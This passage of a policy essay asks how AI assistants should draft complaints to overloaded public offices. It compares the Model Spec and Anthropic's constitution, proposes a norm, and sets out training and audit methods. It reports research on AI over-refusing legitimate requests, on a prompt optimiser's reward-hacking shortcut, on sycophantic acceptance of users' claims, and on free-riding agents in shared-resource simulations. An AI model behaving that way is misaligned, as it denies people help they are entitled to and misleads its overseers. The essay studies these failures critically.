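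Japan acted faster, blocking submissions by IP address, the number that identifies an internet connection, during consultations on its national energy plan. Such a block takes little preparation, but it is a poor way to count people, because everyone in a library or shared house may have the same address and a determined campaigner can easily change theirs.

The Dutch response to the surge in objections to property valuations was more precise, because it restricted intermediaries' fees and left homeowners free to object. Limiting fees makes sense when businesses are driving the surge, but it would do little about thousands of homeowners who each ask a chatbot to write an objection.

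### Whether assistants should hold back in the meantime

Some people conclude that limiting demand is entirely the institutions' job. An office sees all its requests and can publish a rule that applies to everyone. The Australian bill supports this view. Ministers had to explain the fees in Parliament, a committee questioned officials about the bots, and opponents had six months to show that the plan was flawed. A developer that trained its assistant to discourage information requests for the same reason could have relied on the same weak evidence, and nobody outside the company could have tested it.

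The opposite view is that developers should limit demand now, because a proper redesign may take ten years and people are already waiting. Meanwhile, governments may resort to fees and closed forms. A developer can change how its assistant writes much sooner, and the change affects every office at once. If some restraint kept a complaints service free and open until its managers could rebuild it, claimants as a group might well be better off.

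That hope depends on officials noticing the restraint and responding to it. Australian agencies don't have to record which requests involve AI, so they might not know that an assistant had held back. Governments may also want limits for reasons that predate AI assistants. An official review proposed the 40-hour cap and some application fees in 2013, nine years before ChatGPT was released. A developer could therefore turn away thousands of people and the government could still introduce the fees.

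The two views are easier to reconcile if we consider the number of requests separately from their length. Offices have quick ways to limit the number, even if some are unfair, and an assistant in a single conversation is badly placed to do it for them. But fees and limits per person don't make requests shorter. An office could set a page limit, but Schmitz and colleagues note that it can be unclear whether the law allows restrictions on free-form submissions. An assistant can already write one page instead of fourteen, and the claimant usually loses nothing.

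Offices need time to catch up, which is a good reason for assistants to write concisely in the meantime. It is a much weaker reason for them to refuse to help with complaints, because an office that urgently needs fewer complaints can limit them itself and take responsibility for the decision. The hardest case is a small office with no payment system, no identity checks and no money for either. Even that office can ask the public to limit complaints, for example to one per household, and an assistant can pass the request on to users.

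### Pressure for reform

Restraint by assistants could also delay the reforms it was supposed to allow time for. Suppose 1,000 people are entitled to a £100 benefit, but only 400 claim it, and the government budgets £40,000 for next year because it spent that much this year. If assistants helped another 300 people claim, spending would rise to £70,000 and ministers would have to respond. If assistants discouraged those 300, the budget would look large enough, and the government would have no reason to simplify the form.

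Ministers might respond by keeping the budget at £40,000 and paying all 700 people about £57 each. The original 400 would each lose about £43, which could be serious for a poor household. Still, the other 300 are just as entitled, and it is hard to see why they should go without so that the government can pay the first 400 in full.

Pressure has produced little reform so far. None of the redesigns in the 84 cases was broad, and the Australian government's first idea was to restrict requests. Having assistants help without limit to force governments to modernise therefore risks lengthening other people's waits without bringing reform. But most of these surges are only a few years old, and large redesigns take longer than that.

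If an assistant writes a shorter complaint, the Ombudsman still counts it as one complaint, so its figures would still show how many tenants need help, and its managers could use them to ask for more staff. If the assistant refuses to write the complaint, the tenant's problem usually doesn't appear in those figures. A developer that did refuse some requests could publish how many it had turned away for each office, which would at least show officials the demand they weren't seeing.

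Temporary restraint also has no obvious end. A developer might promise to hold back until an office modernised, but the office would have less reason to modernise while the queue stayed short. The people who had stopped asking would be unable to complain about the delay.

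## How to write the norm without paternalism

An assistant can write shorter letters without hiding demand from the offices that receive them, but its developer has to turn that idea into instructions a model can follow, and loose wording could easily do harm. A model told to be considerate towards overloaded services might talk tenants out of complaining, and one told to respect every user's choices might write letters from thirty invented neighbours.

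### OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI released the eighth version of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand human values so that they can use good judgment in situations their instructions don't explicitly cover. Requests that are harmless one at a time but burdensome together appear to be one of those situations. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026), a detailed Japanese comparison with the previous version, describes several relevant rules but none for such requests.

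Each principle in the Spec has one of five levels of authority. Nothing in a conversation can override a Root principle, and only OpenAI can adjust a System one. A company that builds a product on the model can change a Developer principle. A user can override a User principle by explicitly asking, and the model sets aside a Guideline whenever the context makes clear that the user wants something else. OpenAI wants to put as many instructions as possible at the Guideline level, to avoid being overprotective.

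Minimising harm, one of the Spec's five values, includes accounting for the foreseeable consequences of a model's actions, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). A longer queue is a foreseeable consequence of ten thousand complaints, but hardly of one. Another value, care, covers the people who appear in a task and those who use or rely on its results. This seems to include the caseworker who reads the letter from the tenant with the mouldy bedroom, but probably not the people behind that tenant in the queue. Under the Spec, the model, now called GPT, should also follow the social and professional norms of the setting. Sending fourteen pages to an office that has asked for one arguably breaks such a norm, but making an honest complaint in one's own name does not.

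The closest match is the principle on side effects, which OpenAI moved from Root to User. As 日本時事新聞 reports, GPT needs explicit and specific permission for side effects that burden the user far more than her request implies, or that harm other people beyond what social norms allow. This gives other claimants little protection, because the person who can give permission is the one who benefits, and a claims company that wants to file a thousand forms will give it.

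OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) had asked the assistant to prefer approaches that cause little disruption to users and non-users. Its examples of side effects were mostly agent actions, such as sending emails or deleting files, so even the older wording applied much better to an agent that files complaints than to a chatbot that drafts them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, regrets the move to the User level, although he reports that, according to Opus, an Anthropic model, it made no practical difference.

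In a passage Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI argues that people lose control over their own choices when a model secretly decides what they truly want or where society should go, and that this risks "paternalism or worse". GPT may point out that a user could regret sending an angry email, but it shouldn't treat its prediction of what she will eventually decide as a decision she has made.

In one of the Spec's examples, a user who once asked GPT not to let him order sweets on impulse now wants a lava cake. GPT should ask whether he means to make an exception or would rather wait a little; ordering the cake without comment and flatly refusing are both violations. The tenant, by contrast, never asked anyone to limit her complaints, so an assistant that held her back would be enforcing somebody else's wish. OpenAI also tells GPT not to turn a request for help into an unwanted lecture, which would rule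 out a paragraph about the pressures on public services.

### Whether the model may pursue social benefit

In the 2025 version, OpenAI told the assistant to consider the company's goal of benefiting humanity when interpreting the rules, but never to act directly on that goal unless explicitly instructed. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) defended this limit on the grounds that the company would be adjudicating morality on a very broad scale if it trained models to decide which instructions to obey based on its own view of what is good for society.

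It is unclear whether the October version keeps that sentence, and 日本時事新聞 does not report either way. The idea behind it probably remains, since GPT's central goal is now to carry out the Spec and its intent faithfully, and the warning about deciding for future society makes a similar point. Mowshowitz also finds the new Spec philosophically and practically similar to the old one. If the idea remains, GPT should not adopt shorter queues as a goal of its own. OpenAI could still write a rule about brief letters, because a model that follows a published rule isn't pursuing its own goal.

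The 2025 Spec did apply reasoning about scale to one subject, the model's own refusals. OpenAI told the assistant not to avoid a topic if avoiding it in many conversations could keep certain views out of public debate. A policy of refusing to help with complaints would raise a similar worry. One of OpenAI's red lines, which Mowshowitz reports are unchanged, also commits the company not to let its models be used to erode participation in civic processes. An advocate of limits could cite the same red line against a campaign that floods a consultation with forged comments.

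### Anthropic's constitution

Anthropic calls its equivalent document for Claude a constitution. Mowshowitz describes the Model Spec as a set of principles and rules of action, and says the constitution emphasises character and virtue. He thinks this contrast may have widened with the October update.

His contrast is about the general approach and leaves open how to treat a queue. A considerate person might keep a letter short for the caseworker's sake, while a loyal one might include everything that could help the client. As far as these published accounts show, neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has told its models what to do about aggregate burden.

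### A rule, a default or judgment

In its March post, OpenAI distinguishes hard rules, which users can't override, from defaults, which they can. It also uses decision rubrics, which list considerations for a model to weigh when no mechanical rule fits. A norm about complaints could take any of these forms.

| Form | Example | Predictability | Resistance to abuse | Fit to unusual cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
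| Fixed rule | Write at most three complaints a year to one office for one user | High | Hard to argue with, but a second account evades it | Poor, since it stops a volunteer at an advice centre |
| Default | Write one page unless the user asks for more | Fairly high, if users know they can change it | Low, since anyone can decline | Good, since the user knows her own case |
| Open judgment | Take the office's workload into account | Low, since similar users may get different answers | Low, since users can invent a story | Good if the relevant facts are in the conversation |

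OpenAI's reasons for writing guidance down apply strongly here. A model has only the current interaction to go on, which rarely reveals the user's full situation or what happens to the answer afterwards. Specific guidance also reduces variation in responses to similar prompts. Two tenants with the same mould problem should not get different help because one mentioned that the Ombudsman was busy.

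OpenAI accepts that better models will need fewer rules for subjects such as mathematics, but argues that intelligence doesn't settle which trade-offs to make between values, and that vague instructions cause bigger problems as models do more. Greater capability also wouldn't give a model access to the files of the people ahead of the tenant.

Judgment is hard to avoid in some places, because no list could cover every way a person's account might support a complaint, or every fact that a short draft has to keep. A sensible norm would therefore combine a fixed rule against deception, defaults for length and suggestions, and judgment about whether a request has any basis.

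### A candidate norm

The clauses below are drafts for testing and do not come from any company's rules. Each depends on information the assistant can find in the conversation, in a file the user supplied or on the office's website.

| Clause | What the assistant has to see |
|---|---|
| **Help** anyone whose own account gives some basis for the request, however busy the office is. | What happened, and what she wants the office to do |
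| **Write briefly and accurately** by default, and keep every fact and ground the claimant may need. | Her dates and documents, and any published advice on length |
| **Mention a joint route once**, only if it exists and she keeps her rights. | The office's rules for joint cases, other people she says are affected, and her deadline |
| **Give the real reason** for each suggestion, including any benefit to other people. | The reason the assistant is relying on |
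| **Accept a no**, and then do equally good work on what she asked for. | Her answer, or the fact that she ignored the suggestion |
| **Limit help** only for deception, baselessness or bulk filing by one sponsor. | An admission, a contradiction in her own account, or a client list or count of filings |

"Some basis" is a deliberately low bar. The tenant meets it by describing two winters of mould and a landlord who hasn't fixed it. If her account has too little detail to tell, the assistant should ask a question before doubting her. A backlog, an angry tone or a suspicion that many other people are asking for the same thing should not affect the answer.

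The second clause targets repetition, threats and unchecked case law. It has no page limit because a complaint about two years of failed repairs needs more room than one about a missed appointment. Such a default favours confident users, who know they can ask for a longer version, so the assistant should always list what it left out and offer to restore it. The October Spec neither requires nor prevents this default. OpenAI removed most of its detailed style rules and leaves style largely to users' preferences.

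The clause on joint routes rules out most suggestions an assistant might be tempted to make. It can't propose a group complaint about damp if joining might mean the tenant gets no decision on her own bedroom, or a petition that a council counts as a single objection. If the assistant can't confirm how a joint route works, it shouldn't suggest it. Where the assistant has a memory, "once" should apply across conversations too. 日本時事新聞 reports that under the October Spec, GPT should carry over preferences and corrections so that users needn't repeat them, while keeping what a user said separate from what GPT inferred. If a tenant declined a joint complaint about her bedroom, the assistant shouldn't assume she would also decline one about the communal boiler.

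An assistant can give its reason in half a sentence: "I've kept this to a page, which is easier for the caseworker and makes your dates hard to miss." This is better than hiding from the user that it shortened the letter partly for the caseworker, though defenders of neutral compliance may find even a brief explanation intrusive.

After a no, the assistant must write the long version as well as it can, rather than quietly produce a limp one.

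The limits need careful wording because each could be stretched to cover ordinary users. Deception means misleading the office about who is speaking, how many people agree or what happened. A request is baseless if the user's own account contradicts it, as when she wants compensation for a flood she says never happened. A sincere but weak claim isn't baseless. The assistant should tell her that she will probably lose, then write the claim if she still wants it. This standard is more lenient than the rule for lawyers.

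Bulk filing by one sponsor means that an organisation, rather than the people it names, decides what to send and sends it. The developer would have to choose and publish a threshold, and 50 submissions a month to one office would do for a trial. Above that threshold, the assistant would follow the office's bulk procedure and published limits, if it has any, and each submission would need a ground specific to its case. For an office with no such procedure or limits, only the requirement for a specific ground would apply.

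These clauses need different levels of authority. Brevity works well as a Guideline, since the assistant should drop it when the context calls for detail. The limits on deception and bulk filing would be useless if a user could waive them, so in OpenAI's scheme they would have to be System or Root principles.

### Five cases

Mowshowitz criticises many of the October Spec's new examples because their answers are overdetermined, so the examples teach little about difficult choices. The three positions mostly disagree on the cases here.

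| Case | Neutral compliance | Steering | Refusal and capping |
|---|---|---|---|
| One disability appeal to an overloaded tribunal | Writes it | Writes it, but shorter | Writes it under a yearly cap, refuses under a limit based on the queue |
| One resident wants 30 objections in different voices | Writes them unless the resident plainly means to use false names | Suggests one good objection | Refuses |
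| A campaign helps 5,000 real supporters write their own | Helps them all | Suggests a petition | Stops when the campaign's account reaches its limit |
| A journalist has 200 information requests | Writes them all | Suggests published data or fewer requests | Stops early, unless it counts requests by office |
| A firm's agent contests every parking charge | Files them all | Suggests dropping weak cases, which the firm can decline | Stops at the cap |

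Under the candidate norm, the assistant gives full help to the person appealing against a refusal of disability benefit and doesn't mention the tribunal's queue as a reason to hold back. But the brevity default could weaken her appeal. Suppose she says she can walk to the shop, but on three days a week she can't get out of bed. A half-page appeal might include the first fact and omit the second, even though the second could decide the case. The assistant should ask about her bad days and include them, even if the appeal runs to three pages. It has no reason to suggest a joint appeal, because the tribunal has to decide how her condition affects her.

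The resident who wants 30 objections to a housing development may be drafting them for neighbours who have agreed to write, perhaps because some councils count letters separately but treat a petition as one objection. His request for "different voices" suggests that he wants to hide who wrote them, but doesn't prove it, so the assistant should ask who will send them. If he says he will send them himself under made-up names, it should refuse to write any of the 30 and offer to write one strong objection in his own name. If he says his neighbours will send them, it can ask for each neighbour's name and reasons and write from those, or give him a short list of questions to pass round. This would give an honest organiser better letters. The resident could still lie, but he would have to invent 30 sets of reasons.

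A campaign with 5,000 real supporters might look like a sponsor filing in bulk, but the supporters decide what to say and whether to send it. The norm therefore sets no limit on the number of submissions. It requires each person to give her own reason, and to read and approve the final text under her own name. The assistant shouldn't recommend a petition unless the council would give it similar weight to individual submissions.

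Shorter letters can save officers a lot of reading. In an invented example, an officer who reads 240 words a minute needs about 139 hours to read 5,000 letters of 400 words each. If the campaign puts its technical evidence in one shared document and each supporter writes 150 words, the letters take 52 hours. Every supporter still gets a say, and the officers save more than two working weeks. A small council could still struggle with 52 hours of reading. The norm still permits this, because the alternative is to choose which of the 5,000 residents may be heard.

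How the assistant should respond to the journalist depends on where her 200 requests are going. If she is asking 200 councils the same question to compare them, each council gets one request. At three hours each, the requests take 600 hours of public employees' time in total, but no single office is close to overloaded. The assistant should check whether the councils have already published the figures, and it might suggest trying the wording on five of them first. If the question turns out to be ambiguous, she can then fix it before 195 more councils send useless replies and have to answer again.

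If all 200 requests are going to one council, it is in her interest to send fewer. The council could combine similar requests under the 2004 Regulations, and at three hours each, the seventh would take the total past its 18-hour limit. The assistant should explain this and offer to help her choose the most important records. If she says no, it is hard to say how the trial threshold of 50 a month should apply, because she has a legitimate purpose but is also a single sponsor filing in bulk. The norm would let her continue as long as each request had its own point and the council had set no relevant limit, though people who favour caps will think this too generous.

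The parking firm's instruction to contest "every" charge is a visible fact that counts against it, because it shows that nobody has looked at the individual cases. Suppose the firm has 1,000 clients, and their files show a ground of appeal for 400 of them, such as a broken ticket machine. If an adjudicator needs 20 minutes per appeal, contesting every charge takes 333 hours. Under the norm, the agent would first put a few questions to the other 600 drivers, because a missing ground may only mean that nobody asked. If 60 of them have a ground, the agent files 460 appeals, which take 153 hours. It tells the remaining 540 why it hasn't filed, so they can appeal on their own before the deadline.

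The firm might object that this costs its clients money, since an authority sometimes cancels a charge just because it missed the deadline to reply. That is true, and a driver with no grounds for appeal might benefit. But a company that fills the queue in the hope of missed replies profits from the delay at the expense of drivers who were charged because a ticket machine was broken. A more serious objection is that the firm may switch to a less scrupulous supplier, which would leave the adjudicator no better off.

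A developer also has more ways to control an agent than a chatbot. In 2025, OpenAI required agents to work within an agreed scope, which had to cover acceptable side effects, when to pause for approval, and a time limit. The firm's scope could include the number of appeals, the office that will receive them, and what counts as a ground for appeal. If the firm gives the agent false grounds, the developer can act against the firm's account. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) warn that customers who break or circumvent the company's rules may lose access.

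### A complaint about the assistant's own maker

Suppose a user believes that the company behind her assistant kept conversations she had deleted, and she asks the assistant to help her complain to a data protection regulator. Advice to wait, write less or contact the company first might be good, but it would also benefit the company.

The Model Spec has offered some protection against this. In the 2025 version, under "No other objectives", OpenAI forbade the assistant to pursue revenue for the company. In its example, a user short of money is considering a paid plan, and the assistant should tell him that the free one might be enough. The same principle should stop an assistant from weakening a complaint to save its developer a fine.

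The same document also listed protecting OpenAI from legal and reputational harm among the company's own goals. OpenAI explained in March 2026 that the section containing these goals doesn't instruct the model directly but should help resolve ambiguity in applying the Spec. This is a good reason to avoid vague wording about overloaded offices. If a model had to decide how much consideration a busy regulator deserved, the company's interest in avoiding complaints could influence the answer without anyone intending it.

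The candidate norm therefore needs another clause. If a request concerns the company that made the assistant or the one that runs the product, the assistant should disclose the connection. It should not suggest that the user complain jointly, informally or later unless the office receiving the complaint requires it. It could tell her, "The company you're complaining about made me, so you may want someone independent to check this draft." If the regulator expects her to write to the company first, the assistant should show her the regulator's own page so she can check. It can still keep the complaint short, but it should list every ground it left out. The complaint should be as good as one about a competitor and no harsher, since adding accusations to prove the assistant's independence would also serve her badly.

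Companies that build products on the model pose the same problem. A housing association could run a tenants' chatbot and instruct it not to discuss the Ombudsman, and developers' instructions outrank users'. OpenAI defended giving developers broad latitude partly by arguing that those who restrict their users too much will be less competitive. That argument works for a recipe app, but a tenant can't easily change landlords to get a better chatbot. The clause would have to rank above the Developer level to protect her. At a minimum, the chatbot should tell her that it can't help with complaints about the landlord and that she can get help elsewhere, so that she doesn't conclude she has nowhere to complain.

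## How to train the behaviour and test for it

Developers have to train a model to follow a clause such as "accept a no", then test whether it does. Both are harder for aggregate burden than for most rules, because a single conversation never shows how many other requests the institution has to handle.

### From a written clause to behaviour

OpenAI says its Model Spec sets out the behaviour the company wants, but not how to produce it. No single method teaches everything in it. A common approach is to train the model on example conversations, then score its responses with a grader and reinforce those that score well.

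Most examples in the Spec pair a compliant reply with a violation, often on a prompt where the right answer is easy to miss. When a user wants a business plan for a tobacco company, the compliant reply starts on the plan, while the violation starts with ethical questions. A pair for the complaints norm might begin with the tenant asking for a letter about her mouldy bedroom. The good reply would be a one-page letter with every repair date, and the bad reply would be the same letter with a paragraph above it about how busy the Ombudsman is. Because the replies differ only in that paragraph, the model is more likely to learn the intended lesson.

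A developer would need many such pairs. *TRUSTMI* (Lasnier, Froger and colleagues, 2026) used pairs of replies that differed only in whether the assistant relied on a claim it couldn't check, such as a user's stated credentials. Claude Opus 5 wrote 2,000 pairs and screened them in a separate step, partly to check that both replies answered the request, and the researchers reviewed a sample by hand. They used the pairs to adjust a model's internal activity rather than to retrain it, but such pairs would also work for training. Their principle that distrust is not refusal suits complaints well. An assistant can doubt the tenant's theory about her landlord's motives and still write a letter that keeps to what she saw.

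The developer then adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the good replies more likely. Examples can't cover every complaint, so next a second model grades replies to new prompts. It receives the clause, the conversation and the reply, and returns a score. For the brevity clause, it could check off each fact the tenant supplied and deduct points for repetition and invented law, and most of all for leaving out something that could decide her case.

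Graders also make mistakes. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) describes a stress test in which a model's verdicts could shift depending on where an exception appeared in the policy. A developer should therefore have the grader score the same replies under several wordings of the same clause, and distrust it if its scores change.

In reinforcement learning, the model writes several replies to one prompt, and training makes the better ones more likely. One method scores each reply and compares its score with the average of the others. If four draft letters score 9, 6, 5 and 4, the first gets 9 − 5 = +4 and the last gets 4 − 6.7 = −2.7. Over many thousands of prompts, the model's letters come to resemble the high-scoring ones.

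Any mistake in the scoring also shapes the behaviour that results. Malenfant (2026), in *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, used a game in which an agent can give up a reward to find out which option is dangerous for its partner, and then post a warning. An automatic method for improving prompts raised the success rate of one model, Muse Spark 1.1, from 22.2% to 100%, but the model now checked for the danger in only 0.3% of cases, down from 51.1%. The option with the highest stated value was always the dangerous one in that version of the game, and the improved prompt relied on this pattern. Success fell to 12.5% when Malenfant changed the pattern and to zero when he reversed it. A grader that rewarded saving caseworkers' time would invite a similar shortcut, since the easiest way to save their time is to talk the tenant out of complaining.

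OpenAI says its models still depart from the Spec because training can lag behind the text, teach something unintended, miss unusual situations, or produce the right answers for the wrong reasons. The last problem is particularly hard to spot. For example, a model might keep every date in a housing complaint only because housing complaints in its training contained dates, and then drop the dates from a school appeal.

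### The system prompt or the weights

A developer could instead put the norm in the system prompt. This is quick, and anyone can read the norm if the developer publishes the prompt. *AI should be a good citizen, not just a good assistant* adds that the model needs no new drive, because it is only following instructions, but warns that its behaviour may be much less sophisticated. For example, the instruction "keep complaints short" gives a model little help with a disability appeal that needs three pages. Companies that build their own apps also usually write their own system prompts, so a housing association's chatbot might never receive the developer's instruction.

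A prompt's effect can depend heavily on its wording. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026), AI agents sharing a fishery voted on a law that would remove one of them. The share that approved their own removal ranged from 2.5% to 91%, depending on a single sentence of framing. Complaint letters are a much less extreme subject, but a developer should still test many versions of a one-line instruction before relying on it.

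A developer that trains the norm into the model's weights can teach it with thousands of examples, and every product built on the model will have it. But outsiders can't read the norm there, and changing it takes longer.

As a compromise, the same article suggests training the behaviour on many examples but having it switch on only when an instruction appears in the prompt. This would suit the brevity default, because the model would learn to write short but complete letters whenever the prompt contained a published instruction to do so, and a legal drafting service could leave that instruction out. The rule against forged signatures should be trained into the weights, because operators shouldn't be able to remove it. Page limits and deadlines change too often for training, so the assistant should look them up.

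### Three likely failures

The first risk is that the model will lecture users. If the grader gives points for considering other claimants, the model will probably start mentioning them everywhere, because a mention is easy to write and reward. A tenant who asks for help with punctuation could get two sentences about pressure on housing services. The training examples should include many conversations in which the right reply never mentions the burden on institutions.

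Brevity could also produce weaker letters for people who say little. Someone who types "damp bad, landlord do nothing" may get a neat letter containing two facts, where a tenant who volunteered ten would get all ten, and a grader could mistake the shorter letter for a concise one. *DLawBench* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 models on interviews with simulated clients, based on 461 Chinese and American court cases. The models did worse with clients who deferred to them or were reluctant to talk, although these clients needed the most guidance. Even the best model, GPT-5.5, met only 58% of the experts' requirements for follow-up questions. To avoid making this worse, a developer should train with simulated users who reveal some facts only when asked, and grade each letter against the full list of facts.

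The third failure is over-refusal. A model that has learned to refuse thirty forged planning objections may start refusing genuine ones, because the requests look alike. Older tests for over-refusal have become too easy to be very informative. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, put 7,664 prompts from ten public collections to six models in August 2026, and found that the models now answer nearly everything in the classic sets of harmless prompts that look dangerous. But outside the harmful sets, each model still had between 9 and 144 prompts that it refused on some tries and answered on others. Jordan counted the models' own refusals separately from blocks by the providers' filters. An auditor of complaints should do the same, because retraining a model doesn't change what a separate filter blocks.

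*RefusalBench* (2026) reports similar problems in biology, where models refused 20% of 4,226 attempts to get help with legitimate research, and three models refused more than half. Neither study gives a refusal rate for complaints or appeals. That rate is probably lower, because biology research is more dangerous than a complaint about damp, but a developer that starts training refusals in this area shouldn't assume it will stay low.

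### How models treat someone who isn't there

The assistant hears only the tenant's account, and her landlord isn't there to dispute it. If the assistant believes everything she says, it may write an overconfident letter, but it can't help her if it doubts everything. Evidence suggests that models tend to believe the user. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, a model accepted a client's legal theory, asked questions that could only confirm it, and wrote the unsupported conclusion into its memo. More than two-thirds of the facts in Zhang and colleagues' cases were in dispute.

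*FIGS* (2026) gives an example from outside the legal field. A user had changed the locks to keep out a man suspected of dealing secretly with collectors, and wanted reassurance that this was proportionate. Grok 4.6 agreed and treated the secret dealing as a fact, although the evidence was some missing items and three enquiries in a notebook.

Telling the story in the first person may make this worse. In *What Did They Mean?* (2026), models sided with the narrator's account in 13 of 36 answers to first-person stories and 7 of 36 to third-person ones. With so few answers, the difference could easily be chance, but the method is good. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026) includes instructions for rewriting a personal dispute in the third person without changing the facts, then checking whether the model still assigns blame the same way. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate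 Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) describes 60 disputes, each written with the user on either side and the two accounts in either order, for a total of 240 prompts.

The test should check whether the letter states as fact only what the tenant knows. It shouldn't mark the letter down for taking her side, because a complaint is supposed to argue for the person making it. If nobody came to inspect the mould, the letter can include that, but it shouldn't add that the landlord deliberately ignored her. The caseworker would have to investigate that claim too, and it could make the rest of her letter less believable.

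### Experiments with shared resources

GovSim, introduced in *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024), is the best-known simulation of how AI models behave when individual choices add up. It puts five agents in charge of a shared resource, such as a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month the agents choose their catches and discuss the results, and the remaining fish double, up to the lake's limit. If each agent takes 10 tons, 50 are left and the lake refills. If each takes 12, the remaining 40 grow to only 80, and the total the agents can safely catch the next month falls from 50 tons to 40.

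Most of the fifteen models the researchers tested did badly. The best, GPT-4o, kept the resource going for all 12 months in 53.3% of runs, while several smaller models never got past the first month. The researchers then added a version of "What if everybody does that?" to the agents' memory, a sentence warning that the resource would shrink if everyone took more than a certain amount. Survival rose by an average of four months. But the sentence also told the agents the safe amount, so part of the improvement may have come from not having to calculate it. Nobody could give an assistant an equivalent figure for complaints to the Ombudsman.

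Those results are now mostly of historical interest. Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*, repeated the fishing experiment, running each set-up only three times. They found that large models could sustain the lake with or without the sentence, while smaller ones failed without it. *Theory of Scene* (2026) uses a version of GovSim with neither the sentence nor the discussions.

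Better reasoning hasn't reliably made agents more cooperative. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) reports that reasoning models tended to free-ride in games where everyone benefits from a common fund, and the literature review in *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) finds no dependable link between reasoning and cooperation. *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (Johnson, 2026) found that mixing different models and letting agents learn by reinforcement increased overload when a resource was scarce, but nearly eliminated it when the resource was plentiful. Current models also differ greatly in how cooperative they are. When Malenfant made agents lose more than they gained by helping a partner, Fable 5 helped 97.9% of the time and Claude Opus 4.8 helped 46.3%.

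Making their own rules also helped agents less when resources were scarce. In Rehm's fishery, when fish were plentiful, no one starved in 75% of runs with agents that could pass laws, compared with 52.5% of runs without laws. The laws made almost no difference when the lake couldn't feed everyone, which is closer to the situation of an overloaded office.

The experiments most relevant to steering test what happens when everyone gets the same advice. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, had 50 GPT agents choose repeatedly between two identical roads. When a daily message named the road that had been less crowded the day before, the average journey took 64 minutes, close to the best possible 60. When the message also warned that many drivers might see it and switch, about 96% of the agents took the other road, and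 the average rose to 95 minutes. With 47 agents on one road and three on the other, any of the 47 could have cut a 95-minute journey to 26 minutes by switching. Groups of people who received the same tip and warning stayed close to an even split.

In a later experiment, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari gave agents a choice of two servers (*Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, 2026). At the last decision, nine jobs remained, and the larger server had room for six and the smaller for two. After learning that the larger server was working again, all nine Claude Haiku 5.5 agents chose it in all 24 runs, so three jobs failed each time while the smaller server stood idle. Agents running on two other models spread the jobs better when each was given a different number, with no instructions about how to use it.

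A steering rule could go wrong in the same way. If an assistant tells every tenant that the landlord's repairs line is quicker than a formal complaint, the line may soon be overloaded, even though the advice looked sensible in each conversation. Before releasing such a rule, a developer should simulate thousands of users who all get the same suggestion.

None of these experiments tests whether an assistant handles honest complaints well. The agents take fish or road space for themselves, and most can see what happened to the resource. An assistant acts for a claimant who may be owed a remedy, and it usually can't see the queue. Its restraint could leave the tenant without her repair, while a GovSim agent gives up only a few tons of fish. The simulations have no equivalent of a claim's merit or of a letter that takes too long to read. A model could do well in GovSim because it has learned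 to take less, and for the same reason discourage people from complaining.

Two papers on AI help with complaints consider the quality of help given to one person at a time, not the combined load on institutions. In *Can LLMs Create Legally Relevant Summaries and Analyses of Videos?* (2025), legal experts assessed letters that a model had drafted from videos, including letters to landlords about housing defects. *Grahak-Nyay* (2025) describes an Indian chatbot that sends consumers to the company first and the authorities later, and proposes scoring its conversations on helpfulness, accuracy and brevity. Chen and colleagues could easily have missed research on overloaded institutions in their review of assistants that affect other people, because they searched for words such as "bystander" and "shared account" but not for queues, caseloads or public offices.

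### An audit with paired prompts

An audit could test the complaints norm by sending a model pairs of requests that differ in one fact. Academics, journalists or a regulator could run it without the developer's cooperation.

| What differs | First version | Second version | Result the norm calls for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Load on the channel | No mention of a queue | The office has a long backlog | Equally good letters |
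| Type of target | A private landlord | A council landlord | Equally good letters |
| The model's maker | A complaint about a competitor | The same complaint about the maker | Equally good letters, with the connection disclosed |
| Politics | The user campaigns for one party | The user campaigns for its rival | Equally good letters |
| Fluency | Standard English | The same facts in a learner's English | The same facts and grounds in both letters |
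| Number of filings | First complaint this year | Twelfth, about a new problem | Equally good letters |

The audit also needs pairs of requests that should get different answers. For example, the model should help a resident who wants 30 objections for neighbours who have agreed to write, but not one who plans to invent the neighbours. Without such pairs, a model that responded only to the word "complaint" would pass.

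To measure completion, the auditor can label each response as Jordan did, as complied, partly complied, refused, or asked for clarification. Asking for clarification shouldn't count as a failure when the model needs the answer to write a good letter. The prompts should ask for the letter itself, because a model might explain how to complain but refuse to write the complaint. When Jordan took 265 refused requests for usable material, such as code or text to send, and rewrote them as requests for an explanation, the models answered 263 of them.

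To judge draft quality, graders should see only the letter and a list of the user's facts, so that they can't tell which version of the prompt produced the letter. They can count the facts the letter keeps and the legal claims it invents. The rubric in *Same Facts, Different Remedy* (2026) could help them assess other aspects of quality. Graders use it to rate bank complaints on features such as how severe the financial harm is and how clearly the text alleges an error, without judging whether the complaint is justified.

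Steering is easy to count, but undisclosed steering is harder to detect because we can't directly observe why a model suggests something. Pairs of prompts that differ only in whether they mention a backlog can help reveal it. Suppose a model suggests an informal route in 12% of replies when the prompt doesn't mention a backlog and in 30% when it does, but always explains the suggestion by the user's own interests. Apart from chance, the backlog must account for the extra 18 percentage points, and the model isn't telling users about it.

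To test whether the model accepts a user's decision to decline its suggestions, the auditor replies to each one with "No thanks, please write the full letter." Graders then compare the resulting letters with those written for users who asked for the full version at the start. If the letters written after a user declines contain fewer facts, the model is in effect penalising people for declining.

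### How many prompts the audit needs

Suppose the true refusal rates are 4% when the office is quiet and 6% when it is busy. A two-point difference may seem small, but if a million people a year asked for help with complaints, it would mean 20,000 more refusals. The usual formula for the number of prompts in each arm is:

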